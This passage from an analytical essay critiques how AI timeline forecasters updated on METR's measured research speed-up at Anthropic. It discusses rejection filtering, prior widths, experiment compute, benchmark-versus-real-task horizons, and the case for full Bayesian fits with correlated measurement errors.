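The procedure therefore conditions on the measurement, with a likelihood of one for runs consistent with it and zero for all others. This is the rejection method that Sunnåker and colleagues describe, and the surviving runs give the posterior.

After filtering, the simulations' median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027, three months after the measurement. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of reaching that milestone before 2029, and the others had expected it later.

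Part of the reason is AI's research taste, which METR never measured. In the typical surviving run, AI already matched the median human researcher's taste by September 2026. A high speed-up is more likely if AI is already good at research, so runs with better research taste were more likely to pass the filter.

The forecasters also tried requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, which made the forecast later. Growth from 1.2 to 1.7 is slower than in most of the runs that match only the November figure. Some arithmetic shows how much the earlier value matters. If the excess over 1 grows exponentially and reaches 0.7 in November, its doubling time depends on its value six months before:

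| Speed-up in May 2026 | Growth of the excess by November | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7-fold | 2.1 months |
| 1.2 | 3.5-fold | 3.3 months |
| 1.3 | 2.3-fold | 4.9 months |

A difference of 0.1 in either direction, well within the error of any such estimate, changes the doubling time by more than a month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, points out more generally that small changes in the acceleration can move the forecast dates greatly.

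### Simpler extrapolations

Lifland and colleagues compared the filtered model with several simpler methods, most of which ignore any further speed-up from automation.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
| Filtered model, also 1.2 in May | Later |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
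| Uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model of self-improving software | Some time in 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

The two dates for research taste depend on whether the method allows for uncertainty in its parameters. The two dates for uplift per index point depend on whether we trust the staff's reports of earlier uplift or assume AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago. Davidson's model directly gives a date for superintelligence, about a year away, but only if software can keep improving itself without more hardware.

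The methods agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence. The forecasters used the filtered runs to judge which settings of the taste extrapolation were plausible, so those two methods are not independent. Two of the other methods use staff reports, and nearly everything depends on data from Anthropic.

Every author ended up forecasting that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), meaning AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028. This was a large change for Eli Lifland, who in August had put even the Automated Coder, an earlier milestone, at January 2030.

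METR's result influenced these forecasts the most, but the authors again used their judgment to combine the methods. The straight-line extrapolation of research taste would support a date in 2027 even without the filter. The filter adds a forecast of how automation changes the pace of progress, which matters most for what comes after the Superhuman AI Researcher.

### A forecast made from the tail

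Out of 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's August inputs, fewer than 400 would have reached 1.7, and the filter would keep only those close to it. If it kept 100, their median could easily fall anywhere from the 40th to the 60th percentile of the true filtered distribution.

Running more simulations would reduce that noise, but it wouldn't fix the more serious problem, which is the shape of the tail. Forecasters think hard about the median of an input and perhaps about its 80% range. They have much less idea whether a value at the 98th percentile should be twice or three times the median, or which extreme values tend to occur together. These assumptions about the tail hardly affect the median of an ordinary forecast, but the filtered forecast depends on them because only the extreme runs remain.

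The widths of the priors also decide which input takes the blame for a surprise. Suppose the logarithm of the speed-up is the sum of two parts: c, which depends on how capable AI already is at research, and k, which depends on how much speed-up a given capability produces. Give them independent normal priors with standard deviations σ_c and σ_k. If the observed sum is d higher than expected, the mean of c rises by

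d × σ_c² / (σ_c² + σ_k²)

The update attributes 80% of the surprise to capability if the prior for c is twice as wide as the prior for k, and 20% if it is half as wide. In the first case, AI is much closer to replacing researchers than expected. In the second, it is only a little closer, but it is more useful than expected before it can replace them. A single measurement of the speed-up cannot distinguish between these cases, so the forecast depends on prior widths that the modelers set by judgment.

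The high level of research taste in the surviving runs suggests that higher AI capability explains a good part of the surprising measurement. People could at least check whether AI in September 2026 had the taste of a median researcher. If it did not, many of the surviving runs should be discarded too.

### When the surprise counts against the model

Filtering rescales the surviving runs so that their probabilities add up to one, whether 40% of the original runs survived or 0.4%. This hides how badly the model predicted the measurement. Anyone who thinks the model might be wrong should also consider the share of runs that survived.

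For example, suppose a person is initially 90% confident that the model is roughly right, and the observation has a 4% probability under the model. Suppose it has a 30% probability under some alternative with a prior of 10%. The posterior odds are 0.9 × 0.04 to 0.1 × 0.3, or 36 to 30, so the probability that the model is wrong rises from 10% to about 45%. The 30% is invented, but any alternative under which a large speed-up was likely would become more probable in the same way.

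An error in the model would not necessarily mean later dates. The AI Futures Project looked for badly set parameters and faults in the model's structure. Its analysis was highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion, but one of the top candidates involved coding by AI that is close to the Automated Coder level. This is a natural place to look, because the December 2025 model had reduced the speed-up that AI provides before it automates coding.

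If AI close to the Automated Coder level speeds up research more than the equations allow, the filter can reproduce the 1.7 only by selecting simulations with extreme values of other inputs, such as research taste. Those values make the later milestones arrive too early. The forecasters could have changed the equations first and then filtered the simulations, but they thought the matter was urgent and wanted to publish quickly.

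### One value for a wide range

The filter left out METR's own uncertainty, which was large. The value to match also depends on choices that reasonable people disagree about. dprkay (2026) replotted the index in *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, and found that a jump when Mythos, a larger family of Anthropic models, arrived also matches the data quite well if growth afterwards is 1.63 times as fast as before. The next table applies the formula for a_AI to several figures, first with METR's guess of an 80% share and then with 50%.

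| Basis | Total acceleration | Due to AI, at 80% | Due to AI, at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's lowest result across analysis choices | 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| dprkay's growth after a jump | 1.63 | 1.50 | 1.32 |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| METR's highest result across analysis choices | 2.9 | 2.52 | 1.95 |

The August model would have found several of these values much less surprising than 1.7.

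A smoother likelihood would gradually reduce a run's weight the further it was from 1.7. For example, the prior could be lognormal, with a median speed-up of 1.25 and a 4% chance of more than 1.7. If METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is an 80% interval, and AI accounts for 80% of the excess over 1, the measurement becomes 1.7 with a range of about 1.24 to 2.6. Combining this with the prior gives a central estimate of about 1.36. Using METR's narrower statistical interval of 1.5 to 2.8 instead, as a 95% interval, gives about 1.5.

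Both results are well below 1.7, because a noisy measurement should not completely override a confident prior, as it does in an all-or-nothing filter with a narrow tolerance. The filter's update is therefore too large for anyone who trusts the August priors. People who no longer trust those priors also have less reason to trust the filtered runs, which were drawn from them.

Mowshowitz thinks METR was implying that it had a stronger case than it could show publicly. If so, the true likelihood may be narrower than the public interval. But METR's staff had seen the evidence that Anthropic redacted and still would not have been surprised by 1.3, and their view is the best guide to how wide the likelihood should be.

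### Experiment compute as a rival cause

Karthik Tadepalli endorsed METR's findings in an explainer but later came to doubt the conclusions people were drawing from them. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute that researchers use for experiments. A model by Greenblatt implies that if experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

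He also thinks this growth very likely. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computation, since otherwise they would wait for results. In a follow-up, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses Greenblatt's equation:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If labour and compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli concludes that allowing for the extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. In the table above, a 50% share reduces METR's 1.9 to 1.45.

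If the company bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers faster, it is fair to say that AI caused the acceleration. But this doesn't support the forecast, because a speed-up that depends on both research labour and extra compute will be harder to repeat. Better AI can keep raising research labour, but more experiment compute requires chips that a company has to buy or take from other uses. METR saw internal data on compute, and its redacted evidence may address this objection, but outsiders cannot tell.

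Tadepalli next argues that the labour uplift needed to explain the acceleration is too large to believe. In his earlier calculation, researchers had to work 7 times as fast to produce an overall speed-up of about 1.6. In the equation above, that much extra labour multiplies software progress by 7^0.55, or 2.9. Losing 91% of experiment compute would cancel the gain, because 0.09^0.45 is about 1/2.9. So a company with this uplift should prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute, or by a similar calculation 98% of its researchers, to losing its best AI. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree.

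When OpenAI asked its own researchers, they estimated that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli derives an uplift of about 1.3 from these answers. Giving up 30% of compute multiplies progress by 0.7^0.45, or 0.85, which an uplift of that size would roughly offset. This uplift speeds up overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

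The survey is better evidence than a poll in which staff choose a multiple with an emoji, because it makes people think about what they would trade. But it covers another company, and it compares new AI with older AI rather than with no AI. Tadepalli expects Anthropic's true uplift to be higher than the survey implies. His argument makes a general speed-up of 7x or 12x hard to accept, but it does not explain why the index has risen faster. Anyone who accepts the argument has to find another cause, such as experiment compute or a change in how well the index tracks ability.

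He also points to Google DeepMind. Its new public models have caught up, even though its internal data on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If AI uplift already determined which company led, a company with less uplift should have fallen further behind. He acknowledges that there is probably still a gap between the companies' unreleased models.

### No evidence yet about the later stages

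METR measured progress while people were still doing part of the research. The forecast for TED-AI also depends on what happens after AI has taken over the research, and Tadepalli objects that METR's data provide no evidence about that step. Many people with long timelines accept that AI may automate AI research but think it will then lack data from other kinds of work, so they had no reason to change their minds in November.

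The filter moves the date of TED-AI because the model uses the same equations before and after full automation, so a run that starts fast usually stays fast. But this link between the two stages is an assumption of the model, and the new measurement did not test it. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) likewise updated strongly towards early automation of AI research but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards.

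This objection does not affect the date for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Mowshowitz, who thought the team had updated in the right direction, gave somewhat under 50% odds of reaching that milestone in 2027. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also complained that people should have updated months earlier on what the companies were already saying, and asked whether they were really so sensitive to the exact points on one graph. The filter is that sensitive, because it matches a single value taken from that graph.

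### What companies see on real tasks

Ramez Naam's objection concerns how capable AI is now. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give to AI. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, even when he matched the models. For the strongest AI on 1 September, he inferred a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

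Naam adds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the AI 2027 scenario or an extension of METR's trend would predict. He attributes the difference to the kind of tasks that benchmarks use. A computer has to be able to mark them right or wrong, so they tend to be tidier than the problems in ordinary research.

The filter did not use time horizons, so these data do not directly contradict it, but they are relevant to the runs it kept. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, while replacing human researchers requires AI to do messy ones as well. If AI fails at many real tasks that take a person 15 minutes, it is harder to believe that it already had a median researcher's taste in September. Judging which experiment to run is a different skill from finishing a task unaided, but a model of AI research should predict both, and one could condition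 it on both.

Naam's essay answers three objections: that the capabilities index is a poor basis for inferring horizons, that Anthropic may be far ahead, and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. The third is the strongest objection to a horizon measured at 80% success. If 15% of tasks are impossible, AI has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which it will manage only on very short tasks. Impossible tasks could explain much of the gap in levels, but they explain less of the slow growth, unless their share also rose as staff gave AI harder work.

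The reply about Anthropic matters most for the filter, because the 1.7 came from Anthropic alone. DeepMind's recent models are some indirect evidence against a large lead. Anthropic had not published data as detailed as OpenAI's on real tasks, and Naam called it irresponsible to withhold the evidence while announcing that AI might soon double the pace of its progress.

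## What a full Bayesian fit would change

The November filter conditioned one model on one number. A full Bayesian fit would compare each simulation with many measurements, allow for the error in each, and update all the inputs together. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a fit of a complete timeline or takeoff model. The closest is *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, which fits the growth of time horizons but leaves out the rest of a timeline model. Its results suggest which inputs a full fit could improve, and some arithmetic shows how much that would help the forecast.

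### Which inputs the data can narrow

An input is identifiable if the available data can narrow down its value. The table lists these models' main inputs from most to least identifiable.

| Input | Data that bear on it | How far the data narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | Time horizons, capability indexes, records of computation and spending | To within about 20%, for time horizons |
| Present uplift | Trials, staff surveys, acceleration of capability indexes | Partly, because the sources measure different things |
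| Curvature of the trend | The same time horizons, over a longer period | Hardly, apart from some extreme shapes |
| Threshold | Non-arrival, and how useful AI is at its present level | Mostly from below |
| Returns to research after full automation | Past returns to human research, and the speed-up so far | Hardly at all |

The growth rate comes from the Bayesian reanalysis, which uses a method from educational testing. Each AI has an ability and each task a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a person needs, plus a random term because tasks of the same length are not equally hard. Ability follows a curve over time whose shape the modeler chooses. The reanalysis estimates all of this together, whereas METR first estimates a horizon for each AI and then fits a line through the horizons. Assuming a constant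 doubling time, the joint fit put it at 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1.

That precision applies only to METR's definition of a horizon. People also fail some of METR's tasks, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead defines the horizon by the longest tasks on which AI is still more reliable than the people METR tested. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. Part of the difference comes from the definition itself, because the new measure becomes infinite once AI is more reliable than people at every length. A modeler who switches definitions also has to change the threshold.

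The main obstacle to measuring present uplift is that few people have collected the right data. METR explains that converting time horizons into uplift requires knowing how long people take on a task of a given length when helped by an AI with a given horizon. Measuring that requires something like logs from code editors or screen recordings, which AI companies presumably have plenty of, while outsiders mostly have surveys. Access alone doesn't solve the problem, since researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about how to interpret the internal evidence.

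The reanalysis tried four shapes for the curve. The next table gives the mean date at which each shape reaches two horizons at 50% success, with 95% intervals in brackets. The longer horizon, 125 years, was Eli Lifland's median estimate, as of December 2025, of what an Automated Coder would require.

| Shape of the trend | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Equal doublings | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
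| Steadily steepening (quadratic) | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Flexible (power law) | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The analysis also included a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, like the one in the AI 2027 model. The posterior for that date was practically the same as the prior. This happens when the data can't identify an input. The Bayesian fit still returns a plausible-looking distribution, but it is essentially the one the modeler put in.

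Curvature raises another problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can tell whether AI is improving exponentially without a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. AI capability has no such scale. This matters less for a forecast, because the scale only has to predict the milestone, not have equal units, if the modeler states the threshold on the same scale as the trend. But the extrapolation still has to pass through task lengths that nobody has tested. Drew Nguyen and Fithian point out that tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours may not get harder for AI at the same rate as shorter ones, so the trend could bend in either direction when METR adds them.

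We can learn something about the threshold from non-arrival, as in the earlier worked example, and from how useful AI is at its present horizon, but neither constrains the upper end much. If an AI with a horizon of 27 hours cannot replace a company's programmers, the required horizon is longer than that, but it could be a month or a century, or no finite horizon might be enough.

Returns to research after full automation are even harder to estimate, since nobody can observe them until the forecast is nearly obsolete. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the rate and ceiling of research automation in Davidson's takeoff model are very uncertain and dominate the model's output. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) presents a variant of the AI Futures Model that separates the skill of picking small experiments that will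 also work at large scale from the skill of telling whether a better score means a better AI. Companies can train AI on the first skill because a larger run soon shows whether the pick was good, so the variant has it improve by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. The second skill is hard to check, so it improves by 0.5. With these settings, AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks arrives in February 2029. Nobody has measured how fast the second skill improves, and raising its rate to 3 moves the arrival 20 months earlier, to June 2027.

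### What better data on the growth rate would do

The figures in this example are illustrative but close to those forecasters have used. Suppose a modeler's prior for the doubling time of horizons is centred on 5.5 months, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in natural logarithms. That puts about two thirds of the probability between 4.1 and 7.4 months. New data suggest 4 months, with a log standard deviation of 0.15.

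When both the prior and the likelihood are normal, the weight of each is one divided by its variance:

prior: 1/0.3² = 11.1

data: 1/0.15² = 44.4

The data therefore get 80% of the total weight of 55.6. The posterior is centred on

exp(0.2 × ln 5.5 + 0.8 × ln 4) = 4.3 months

and its log standard deviation is 1/√55.6, or 0.13. Kokotajlo and Lifland had reached 4 and 4.5 months by hand in April. The formula would have told them almost nothing they had not already worked out.

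Now let N be the number of doublings that AI still needs and D the doubling time. If all doublings take equally long, the wait is T = N × D, so

ln T = ln N + ln D

If the two are independent, their log variances add. If N has a median of 12 and a log standard deviation of 0.5, the log standard deviation of the wait is √(0.5² + 0.3²), or 0.58, before the new data and √(0.5² + 0.13²), or 0.52, afterwards.

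| What the modeler knows | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Wait | 80% range of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the priors | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 31 to 139 months |
| Also the data on doubling time | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 26 to 99 months |
| The doubling time exactly (4.3 months) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 27 to 97 months |
| Twice as much about the threshold, no new data on doubling time | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 40 to 109 months |

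The middle three columns give log standard deviations. The new data bring the median forward by 15 months, from 66 to 51, but barely narrow the range relative to the median. Even if the doubling time were known perfectly, the upper end of the range would be more than three times the lower end. Halving the uncertainty about the threshold narrows the range more than removing all uncertainty about the doubling time.

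This imbalance gets worse as AI improves, because the distance to each requirement shrinks while the gap between them stays the same. When the horizon was half an hour, Kokotajlo's requirement of 3 years was 13.6 doublings away and Lifland's requirement of 125 years was 18.9 doublings away, a ratio of 1.4. From a horizon of 30 hours, they would be 7.6 and 13 doublings away, a ratio of 1.7.

How much the threshold matters depends on curvature. One standard deviation either side of 12 doublings is 7.3 and 19.8 doublings. At 4.3 months each, those take 31 and 84 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, they take 23 and 37 months, because the last dozen doublings go by quickly. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore matters less to someone confident of strong curvature. The data don't justify that confidence, and a joint fit would include the uncertainty about curvature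 in its estimate of the date.

### Davidson's three links

If a joint fit did nothing but improve the growth rate, it would hardly be worth the trouble. A better reason for doing one is that some data constrain combinations of inputs without settling any of them. Davidson worked through a case of this after METR's assessment of Anthropic, in words and without a formal model. He divides the process by which AI improves itself into a loop with three links:

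1. More capable AI supplies more research labour.
2. More research labour adds to total research effort, which also depends on computation for experiments.
3. More research effort produces more capable AI.

Progress has sped up, so at least one link must be stronger than a forecaster had assumed, unless something other than AI explains the speedup, such as a burst of hiring or of computing power for experiments. Davidson made his largest update on the link from capability to labour. Capabilities had advanced by about two years' worth of ordinary progress, and useful research labour had grown far more than he would have expected from that much progress.

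Davidson changed his view only slightly on how labour translates into effort. Faster progress without faster growth in training computation counts against the extreme view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips. It doesn't test the more moderate view, which he finds more plausible, that computation caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. It also doesn't settle whether the best new algorithms only emerge in larger training runs. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several potential bottlenecks.

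Davidson updated a little on how much capability a given amount of research effort produces, because METR thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If progress became easier for a while, the same effort produced more progress than before. Sceptics who doubt that AI labour caused the acceleration should therefore raise their estimate of what research effort achieves by more than others do, and a higher estimate also implies that an intelligence explosion is more likely once AI does all the research.

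A small calculation shows why separate input distributions cannot express this. Suppose, for simplicity, that the speed-up is the product of the strengths of the three links, each relative to what a forecaster expected, so that the logs of the strengths add up. Each log has an independent normal prior with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. If a precise measurement then shows progress running twice as fast as expected, the three logs must add up to ln 2, or about 0.69.

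The links have equal priors, so the mean of each rises by a third of 0.69, or 0.23, which makes each link about 26% stronger. In the posterior, any two links have a correlation of −0.5. If the forecaster then learns that the link from capability to labour is no stronger than originally expected, the other two must account for the full 0.69, and each becomes 41% stronger than under the prior.

A modeler who updates each input separately can get all three distributions right and still lose the correlation between them. After the update, each link has a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.24. Independent draws from those distributions give a present speed-up with an 80% range of 1.2-fold to 3.4-fold, although the measurement fixed it at twofold. Many of the runs therefore contradict the data that the modeler used to set the inputs. The runs in which all three links are strong, or all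 three are weak, also produce the most extreme takeoffs.

Anyone building a formal model would have to address a gap in the argument. Progress may have become easier because companies found a set of easy improvements, which may run out. A temporary windfall like this raises measured progress per unit of effort without making the link permanently stronger, so the sceptic still has an objection that Davidson's summary doesn't answer. A joint model could include the windfall as a fourth term and experiment computation as a fifth, and each would reduce the share of progress attributed to the three links. The size of that reduction would depend on the new term's prior until someone measured its effect.

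Davidson ended up less confident of accelerating progress than the AI Futures Project, and thought the evidence could still go either way. If both wrote down priors and a likelihood, they could compare their assumptions about each link. Without these, a reader can see that one updated "moderately" and the other a lot, but has to guess where they disagree.

### The past as a test

A likelihood also lets people check a model against past data using standard statistical procedures. In a posterior predictive check, one draws inputs from the posterior, simulates new data from them and sees whether the real data look like a typical simulation. A prior predictive check does the same before fitting, with inputs drawn from the prior. *Bayesian Workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and McElreath, 2026) treats such checks as a normal part of building a model, with worked examples including a coronavirus survey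 and golf putting. The AI Futures Project did a prior predictive check more or less by accident in November, when Lifland and colleagues found that the measured speed-up lay in the far tail of their August forecasts.

A harder test is to hold back the most recent data, as Roodman did with economic output. A timeline model fitted to horizons, revenue and capability indexes up to the end of 2025 would have made dated predictions for all of them in 2026. If those predictions turned out wrong, that would cast doubt on the parts of the model that lead up to its threshold, and there would be little reason to trust its forecasts of what comes after. Accurate predictions wouldn't validate the threshold itself, because none of them depends on it.

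Fitting also leaves a record of which inputs moved. A simple measure is the share of the prior variance that the data removed:

1 − (posterior variance / prior variance)

In the example above, this figure is 80% for the doubling time and zero for the number of doublings. It was also about zero for the date of infinite horizons in the reanalysis. If a modeler published it for every input, readers would see which parts of a forecast come from evidence.

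Disciplined forecasters who update by hand can also leave a good record. In August 2025 Greenblatt wrote that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by then. He reported that this had not happened and that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate. He honestly compared a hypothesis with an outcome, but a reader still cannot tell how much the same miss should change anyone else's forecast, because that depends on how likely the miss was under the other hypotheses.

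### Weighing rival curves

A joint fit can also weigh different shapes of the trend, so the modeler doesn't have to choose one. The weights update as the weights on Cotra's anchors would, using each shape's likelihood averaged over the prior for its own inputs. Shapes that spread their probability over many outcomes that never happened lose weight to shapes whose narrower predictions matched the data. *The brms Book* (Bürkner, 2026) covers this method and two others. One scores each model on data left out of the fit and turns the scores into weights. The other, stacking, finds the weights that give the best combined prediction.

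None of these methods extracts much from the present data. In the reanalysis, the scores for the four shapes differed by at most about six points on a log scale. Taken literally, six points would mean odds of 400 to 1, but the scores are noisy estimates, and the reanalysis treated the shapes as tied. The scores measure how well a model predicts a missing result from the results around it. Every sensible curve does that well, and it is the wrong test for a forecaster. Leaving out all the AIs of the last six months and trying to predict their horizons would separate the curves better.

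Equal doublings and the steadily steepening curve reach a 125-year horizon on dates 31 months apart, so moving ten percentage points of weight from one to the other shifts the average date by about three months. Because their scores are nearly tied, the weights will stay close to the modeler's starting values.

Shapes that make bolder predictions are easier to weigh. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons in February:

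h = γ × σ(δ₁ × d + δ₂)

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date, σ is the standard S-curve between 0 and 1, and γ is the ceiling. The paper's aim was to estimate the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow. On this curve, the horizon at the inflection point is half the ceiling. The longest horizon in January 2026 was about five hours, so any version of the curve that had passed its inflection point by then has a ceiling of at most about ten hours. The best public systems reached 27 hours by November. Even allowing for the change of tasks in between, a Bayesian fit would now give those versions very little weight. Curves with later inflection points remain plausible, and a forecaster worried about a plateau would have to switch to one of them.

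### False confidence

Conditioning on data stops modelers from adjusting an input by judgment, which sometimes made up for something missing from the equations. A posterior fitted through a set of equations, such as those of Davidson's takeoff model, can also be both narrow and wrong. If every candidate curve is wrong, more data will only narrow the posterior around the least bad one.

The reanalysis may already be an example. It warned that its intervals were too narrow because the fit treats human task times as exactly known. By November, Kinniment and colleagues had estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, just below the reanalysis's interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. Growth may have sped up, or the new tasks may behave differently, and the fit allowed for neither possibility. The illustrative example gave the data a log standard deviation of 0.15, nearly twice the 0.08 that this interval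 implies, and some widening of that kind seems wise.

Bayesian methods don't protect against a questionable choice of model. The reanalysis estimated that the newest system in its data had a horizon of about 5 minutes for 80% success on a randomly chosen task, while METR's method gave 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian version, using slightly older data, and its results for recent systems were about twice as high as METR's. Two competent Bayesian fits therefore differed by more than a factor of ten. The statistician's best guess was that the reanalysis had pooled tasks that people had completed with tasks whose length someone had only estimated. Errors in those estimates would then look like variation in difficulty, which lowers the 80% horizon.

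The dates change less. The reanalysis can define the horizon by 80% success on a task of average difficulty for its length or on a random task of that length. Switching from the first definition to the second, which is harder to meet, delays the date when the horizon reaches 125 years by 10 to 20 months, depending on the curve.

### Noisy and correlated measurements

A likelihood needs an error for each measurement, and the errors in time horizons are large. METR (2026) estimated in March that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length. When nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of 4. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR relies on such estimates for 29% of its tasks, and for a higher share of long ones. Correcting for the noise might lower the best systems' horizons by about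 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

The choice of tasks matters even more. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours on the full set of tasks but about 7 hours on the private tasks alone. Nearly all the difference comes from a handful of public research engineering tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on those tasks.

METR averages the times of successful human attempts at each task and treats the result as exact. In November, ErnestScribbler's reanalysis included the uncertainty in those times when estimating the horizons and the trend. It also accounted for failed attempts, averages based on very few people and tasks that nobody completed.

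| Source of error | Effect on horizons | Roughly equivalent delay or advance |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty in human times | Intervals 14% wider | None on average |
| Failed human attempts | 28% to 47% longer | 1.5 to 2.4 months |
| A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people | 2.3 times longer or shorter | 5 months |

The last column assumes a fixed required horizon and doublings of 4.3 months. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which take about five months. These errors are tolerable for a forecast whose 80% range spans several years. Doubling times hardly moved, because an error that affects all systems alike shifts the trend line without changing its slope.

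METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, which would make the measured horizons of recent systems too short and the measured trend less steep than the true one. To test this, METR would have to release more data on who attempted which tasks.

Correlated errors are easier to overlook than large ones. Each AI usually attempts a task eight times. If the attempts were independent, with the success rates that a standard fit predicts, about 60% of the sets would be all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. An AI that can do a task once can generally do it again, so the later attempts add little. For n attempts with a correlation of ρ between them, the equivalent number of independent attempts is

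n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With ρ at 0.1, a value METR tried in one of its alternative models, eight attempts carry as much information as 4.7 independent ones, and with ρ at 0.5 they carry as much as 1.8. A likelihood that treats all eight as independent will make the posterior far too narrow.

A modeler who combines horizons, capability indexes, revenue and staff surveys runs the same risk on a larger scale. Better measurement will help with part of this. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's switch to a Bayesian version of its capabilities index, which gives better-justified error estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI systems. A timeline modeler could use those error estimates directly in a likelihood, but would still have to judge how the index correlates with the other sources.

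### Effort

Joint fits take work, even for simple models. *State-space discrete logistic model* is a tutorial that fits a textbook growth curve to 100 simulated data points. It has five unknowns: a growth rate, a ceiling, a starting value and the sizes of two kinds of noise. Process noise changes the true quantity and carries forward, while observation noise affects only one measurement. An AI forecaster would want the same distinction, because a system that scores far above the trend may reflect a real jump in capability or just luck with the tasks it was tested on, and only a real jump makes later milestones arrive sooner. The tutorial was meant to be short, but complications kept coming up. One version of the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, far fewer than 100 data points and no ready-made formula for the likelihood.

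Computing time is a constraint too. The Bayesian reanalysis didn't include a trend with a break in its fit to the full record, partly because the programs took so long to run, although such a trend seemed to fit METR's original graph better by eye. Filtering requires rapidly more runs as measurements accumulate. If one run in ten matched each of five independent measurements, only one in 100,000 would match all five, and a modeler would need 100 million runs to keep a thousand.

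The smoother likelihood that would have suited the November filter is also cheaper than discarding runs. With several measurements, the weight of each run is

w = exp(−½ × Σ ((measured − predicted) / error)²)

This version assumes independent normal errors. It needs no change to the model and can reuse runs that a modeler has already made. The equivalent number of equally weighted runs is (Σw)² / Σw². When this is far below the actual number of runs, a few runs dominate the result. If 10,000 runs are equivalent to only 50, the modeler needs to improve the search method or recheck the equations.

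Programming is now much less of an obstacle. AI wrote nearly all the code for ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, and it wrote the code and some of the text for the growth-curve tutorial. A person who knows the data still has to decide what each measurement measures and how the measurements depend on one another.
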